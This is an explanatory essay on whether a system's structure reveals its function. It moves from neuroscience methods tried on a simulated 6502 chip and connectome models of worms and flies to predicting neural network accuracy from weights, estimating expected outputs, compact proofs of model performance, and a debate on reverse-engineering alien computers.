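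The lesion results are true statements about the chip's powers. For example, the chip can't start Donkey Kong without a certain transistor. But this doesn't establish what the transistor is for. Similarly, a combination lock won't open at 471 without its spring, even though the spring doesn't store the code.

Neuroscientists also look for tuning, in which a cell's activity varies with some feature of what an animal sees or does. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse, and compared how often a transistor switched with the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five they show as examples have no direct role in setting it and probably just behave differently at different stages of the game.

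Several other analyses gave results that looked much like those from brains:

- Sorting transistors by their connections produced several "types", although the chip physically has only one.
- Pairs of transistors showed almost no correlation, yet a model that treated all of them as independent failed badly for larger groups.
- Average activity in different regions had rhythms, which were by-products of the computation.
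- A test of whether one region's past helps to forecast another's correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, where results collect. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
- A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns found some that matched the chip's clock, and one that matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory.

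The last result is the most impressive, but Jonas and Kording could recognise these matches only because they compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

Some of the failures may reflect the experiments more than the methods. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the researchers saw only a narrow range of what the chip does. They acknowledge that lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. The methods might also work better on brains than on processors, for example if brain areas are more specialised than regions of a chip. Still, the researchers had complete data and could perform any experiment they liked, and their analysis fell well short of what an undergraduate knows about processors.

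### Wiring diagrams of worms and flies

A connectome, a map of the connections in a brain, lacks what made the chip's simulation possible, because neurons don't all follow one known rule. Jonas and Kording noted in 2017 that nobody could reconstruct the neurotransmitters, ion channels and response curve of every synapse, the junction through which one neuron signals to another.

In 1986, John White and colleagues published a wiring diagram of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. The diagram shows where the synapses are, but not in general whether each one excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly. It also omits chemical signals that travel between neurons with no synapse between them. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals did not spread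 as models based on the wiring predicted, partly because of chemical signals sent outside synapses. The resulting table of responses, which is a direct measurement of the neurons' powers, predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled the brain of an adult fruit fly with some success, using very simple assumptions. Their model covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Every neuron follows the same rule, in which charge builds up, leaks away and triggers an impulse if it passes a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and each neuron's probable neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits others. The model leaves out most other differences between neurons, direct electrical connections, and chemicals that spread more widely.

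When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Roughly nine in ten of the model's predictions agreed with experiments on real flies. Many of these predictions were about whether a neuron would become active or a movement would occur, which is easier to get right than how active a neuron would be. The model also worked for the circuit that flies use to clean their antennae, so its assumptions held for more than one behaviour. But feeding and grooming are both fairly direct responses to a stimulus, and the model may do worse when a behaviour depends on hunger, memory or mood-like states that last for hours.

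Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the connections from the wiring diagram, but 734 properties of the neurons and synapses were unknown. They set these by training the model, like an artificial neural network, to detect motion in videos. The activity of its cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For instance, the cells that respond to movement in particular directions in the fly also did so in the model, although no recordings of those cells were used to build it.

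The researchers supplied the model with the circuit's function, so by de Kleer and Brown's rule they did not derive function from structure. They derived how each type of cell contributes. Someone who had the wiring of an unfamiliar brain region but did not know what the region does could not use the method as it stands.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied when a network's wiring is enough to predict its activity. They simulated a "teacher" network and gave a "student" network the same connections but unknown properties for its individual neurons. Students trained to produce the teacher's output often did so with different internal activity. Training them to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons usually removed the ambiguity, and the students then predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

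For example, suppose two neurons form a chain, and each multiplies its input by the strength of the incoming connection, which the wiring diagram gives, and by its own gain, which is unknown. If the strengths are 2 and 3 and an input of 1 produces an output of 12, the two gains must multiply to 2, but they could be 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 4 and ½.

| Gain of first neuron | Gain of second neuron | Activity of first neuron | Output |
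|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | ½ | 8 | 12 |

If the wiring is known, a single recording from the first neuron is enough to determine both neurons' gains. Without knowing the wiring, researchers could not use the same recording to separate the gains from the connections.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result, published in a journal in 2025, helps explain why a worm remained so hard to predict even with a complete wiring diagram. But their student networks had the right kind of equations from the start, and nobody can be sure that a model of a real brain does.

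In 2025 the MICrONS project published wiring and recordings from the same cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Researchers working with the project trained a model on the recorded activity alone to predict how neurons would respond to new videos, and it did so successfully. They also used what the model had learned about each neuron to help predict its anatomical type and connections, thus inferring form from powers.

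### Guessing a network's accuracy from its weights

An artificial neural network is more like the processor than like a brain, because anyone who has its parameters and knows its architecture can compute its output for any input. The open question is what they can learn about the network without running it on a very large number of inputs.

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, treated this as a statistical problem. They trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, 30,000 on each of four collections of images, using different training settings. All had the same architecture, with 4,970 parameters. For each collection, they used half the networks to train a predictor to estimate a network's accuracy from its parameters alone, and the other half to test it.

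The best predictor used 56 summary statistics instead of the individual parameters. These were the mean, variance, extremes and quartiles of the weights and biases (constants that each unit adds) in each layer. Its R² score was between 0.984 and 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Predictors given the training settings instead of these statistics scored only 0.92 to 0.94.

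On other networks, the predictor's accuracy estimates drifted from the true values, but it still ranked the networks in roughly the right order. The researchers measured the quality of the ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.6 means the predictor ranks 80% of pairs correctly.

| Networks to rank | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
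|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, same images | 0.85 to 0.93 | 93% to 97% |
| Same architecture, other images | 0.60 to 0.80 | 80% to 90% |
| Much larger networks of another design | 0.28 to 0.59 | 64% to 80% |

For the larger networks, the predictor used only statistics of the last layer, and its rankings matched the networks' accuracy on training images slightly better than their accuracy on new ones. The method therefore works beyond the family of networks it was fitted on, but much less well.

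The predictor also seems to detect whether training went well rather than what a network can do. Suppose someone relabels the ten outputs of a digit classifier so that it answers "4" instead of "3", "5" instead of "4", and so on. The last layer still contains the same numbers in a different order, so all 56 statistics are the same and the predictor makes the same guess. But every answer that was right is now wrong, so a network that was 90% accurate is now at most 10% accurate.

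Unterthiner and colleagues ran a similar test on predictors that received all the parameters. Shuffling the last layer changed the predicted accuracy by only about six percentage points on average, although many of the networks did little better than chance, so there was often little accuracy to lose. They also noticed that in one collection the biases of failed networks had stayed small, which is useful for spotting a bad training run. The predictor relies on the fact that training hardly ever produces a shuffled network.

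### Averages without samples

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has tried to calculate a network's average output from its weights instead of learning a statistical rule. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then applies a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

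The calculation for one unit shows the idea. Suppose the unit has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs vary independently according to a standard normal distribution:

1. The weighted sum is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5.
2. The average of ReLU over a normal distribution with mean 0 is its standard deviation divided by √(2π).
3. The unit's average output is therefore 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

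Estimating this average to within about 0.01 by sampling would take roughly 85,000 random inputs. In a deep network, the values that reach later layers are no longer independent or exactly normal. The method therefore tracks how units vary together and how far their distribution departs from normal, and passes these figures from layer to layer. Tracking more of them takes more computation but gives a more accurate estimate.

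The method beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude and in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rare outputs. This matters when checking whether a system ever does something dangerous, because an event that happens once in a billion inputs will probably not turn up in a million samples.

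But the weights in these experiments were random. The theory guarantees a small error on average over random weights, for sufficiently wide networks whose units apply polynomials, and it requires a precise description of the inputs. Because the guarantee is only an average, the estimate could still be far off for a particular network. Training also gives weights a structure that random numbers lack, and a network's interesting powers presumably come from that structure. The researchers used their estimates to train one network to imitate another in a simple setting, but whether the method works for ordinary trained networks remains open.

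### Proofs of performance

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a trained network's weights what algorithm it follows. They often judge an explanation by whether it looks convincing. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test. The explanation must be used to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy, and the proof must take less computation than running the network on every possible input.

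Researchers trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were transformers, the type behind most language models, but had only one layer. That layer uses attention, which takes a weighted average of information about the four numbers. By examining the networks' weights, the researchers found that the attention a number receives is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, and that the networks then copy the number that receives most of the attention.

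There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof relies on attention being an average. For example, the input 12, 50, 7, 31 has 50 as its largest number and 31 as its last. The network must be right about this input if it is right about every version that keeps 50 and 31 in place and fills the other two places using only 50, 31 and at most one of 12 and 7. The proof therefore has to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers. It understates the network's accuracy somewhat because it counts an input as a failure whenever the network gets one of these simpler versions wrong, even if the network handles the original correctly.

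Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They group the smaller numbers and assume the worst case for each group, or replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume the worst case for the difference.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
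| Worst case over groups | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder sums | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Shortening it by another factor of 16 loses 25 points.

The last two rows differ because of the same fault that makes interval analysis give a wide range for *x* − *x*. Suppose a proof needs the lowest value of *y* + (*z* − *y*), with *y* between 0 and 10 and *z* between 0 and 1. Minimising the two terms separately sets *y* to 0 in the first and 10 in the second, which gives 0 − 10 = −10. Gross and colleagues first move the average effect of *y* from the second term into the first, where it cancels, and then get the correct answer of 0. This requires understanding the network well enough to know where the move helps.

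### Longer proofs or looser bounds

The accuracy these proofs guarantee also depends on how faithful the explanation is. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues found that the guarantee was usually better for networks that matched the simplified picture more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to grade explanations found by other means, with tight bounds as a sign of accuracy and short proofs as a sign of simplicity.

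Two later projects applied the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that add numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the layer of ReLU units, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Yip and colleagues noticed that the angle describing each unit's output was almost exactly twice the angle describing its input. They worked out that each unit computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, so the layer approximates an integral. This interpretation let them set meaningful limits on the layer's error without running it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. It also held up in 150 further networks.

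In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had described different algorithms for the same kind of network, but neither description led to a useful guarantee of accuracy. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' own description covered structure that both teams had missed. It led to a proof that was about three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

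The checking program builds an idealised network from the explanation, calculates how far the right answer outscores the others in that network, and then bounds how much the real network can differ from it. If the explanation is wrong, the difference is large and the program guarantees little or nothing, but a wrong explanation can't make it certify an accuracy that the network doesn't have.

A proof method written for one architecture and task remains valid for any weights, even if someone has tampered with them, whereas the statistical predictor would be wrong if someone relabelled the outputs. But the guarantee is useful only if the network works as the explanation says. Gross and colleagues' methods also worked on networks with different random starting points, and the team checked another 604 networks with different numbers of inputs. A network with a different task needs a new explanation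 and, so far, a new proof by hand.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how the manual work could, in principle, be removed. A crosscoder learns to describe a network's activity in many layers at once as a combination of features, which people can often interpret. The proof replaces each layer's activity with the crosscoder's description and puts an upper bound on the resulting error. If an error of ε in one layer can grow by at most a factor K in the next, and the description of the next layer adds an error *e*, the error in the next layer is at most Kε + *e*.

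This limit can grow quickly. With K = 3 and *e* = 0.01, it is 0.01 after one layer, 0.04 after two and 3.64 after six. The real errors may largely cancel, but proving a tighter limit on that basis requires showing why they do. Gross and colleagues had already had the same problem within a single layer, where multiplying several approximations together gave a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspected that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the errors stay small.

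For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories, the limits were informative within some single layers but too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model. Much of the error came from features that act on the same unit at once. When only the strongest feature was kept at each unit, a crosscoder trained to avoid such overlaps retained about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

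Another way to get a guarantee is to claim less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from a finding about how a network processes one input and certifies that it holds for all inputs within a small distance of that input. The paper applies this method to parts of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but the certified range was loose, by about 30 percentage points in one layer, and the looseness grew with model size. The method also doesn't cover replacing one word with another, which is how most people would vary the input to a language model.

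So the best guarantees still come from networks that do one mathematical task, for which anyone could write a short program. They cover only accuracy on a known set of inputs. An inspector can't use them to find out what else the network could do, which is most of what she wants to know about a large model.

### The memory of an alien computer

In all these cases the researchers knew a good deal about what the system was doing before they started. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen devised a thought experiment about explorers who start without that knowledge. They find a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation and want to know what algorithm it is running. They can watch charges appear and disappear in its memory. He argues that if the algorithm depends on concepts the explorers lack, searching the memory for patterns is a poor way to identify it.

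His example from human computing is a hash table, which stores each item at a place calculated from the item itself, so that a program can find it again without searching. A simple one might have ten slots and use the last digit of each number, so that 47 goes into slot 7. 87 would go into the same slot, so the program needs a rule for handling collisions. Which items collide depends on the data. The table can also sit anywhere in memory, and some programming languages mix a random number into the calculation, so that the same items land in different places each time the program runs.

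An expert who knew about hash tables might recognise one from these traces, but someone who had never heard of them wouldn't know what to look for. Benson-Tilsen thinks such a person would do better to leave the alien machine alone for a while and program her own computer to do something demanding, because she would then run into the problem that hash tables solve. He likewise thinks people should study minds more by examining and deliberately changing their own thinking than by recording neurons.

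He also distinguishes understanding from prediction. Someone could simulate a calculator's circuits in enough detail to predict every answer without having the concept of addition. The simulated 6502 is nearly a real case of this. It predicts everything the chip does by simulating its transistors, but the neuroscientists' methods produced almost nothing an engineer would call an explanation. A few patterns in its activity matched the clock or the signal for reading and writing memory, but Jonas and Kording could tell this only by comparing them with a list of known signals.

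Dmitry Vaintrob agrees with about half of this. In *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, he points out that people have already decoded physics, which is at least as strange as an alien computer, mostly by ordinary science. Between 1900 and 1925, physicists built a theory of which orbits electrons could occupy. Everyone admitted that it made no sense, but it fitted many of the measurements. Werner Heisenberg arranged numbers from that theory in a table, which turned out to contain the beginnings of modern quantum mechanics. Nobody had the right concepts at the start. Vaintrob thinks that rough ideas which explain slightly more than their predecessors tend to lead to the same theory, whatever order people find them in.

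Replies to his post suggest that physics may be unusually easy. Physicists can collect almost unlimited data and easily test their theories. One response is that people who study neural networks can do both even more easily, since they can rerun a network as often as they like and change any weight, though what they want to understand is messier. Another reply is that physics is easier because the parts of physical systems combine in orderly ways, so a method for a small system often works for a larger one. In other fields, a technique may be useless for a problem ten times the size. The proofs of performance seem to scale badly in this way, since errors that are harmless in one layer ruin the guarantee for six layers.

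The work on small networks gives Vaintrob some support, because the explanations improved gradually, as he describes. Researchers produced two incomplete explanations of the networks that combine rearrangements before a third accounted for both, and they found the integral in the addition networks after somebody noticed a pattern in the weights. However, they knew from the start that the networks were adding or combining rearrangements, and they found the answers in long-established trigonometry and group theory. Benson-Tilsen would expect them to succeed in those circumstances.

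Predicting a single number requires much less. The accuracy predictor and the method for averaging outputs both worked, within their limits, without any concept of what the networks were doing. The fly models fall in between. Shiu and colleagues had to know which neurons detect sugar and which move the mouthparts before they could interpret activity in their model, and Lappalainen and colleagues had to know that their circuit detects motion. None of these cases is a clear counterexample to Benson-Tilsen, because in none of them did people learn a concept from a system's form that nobody had before.
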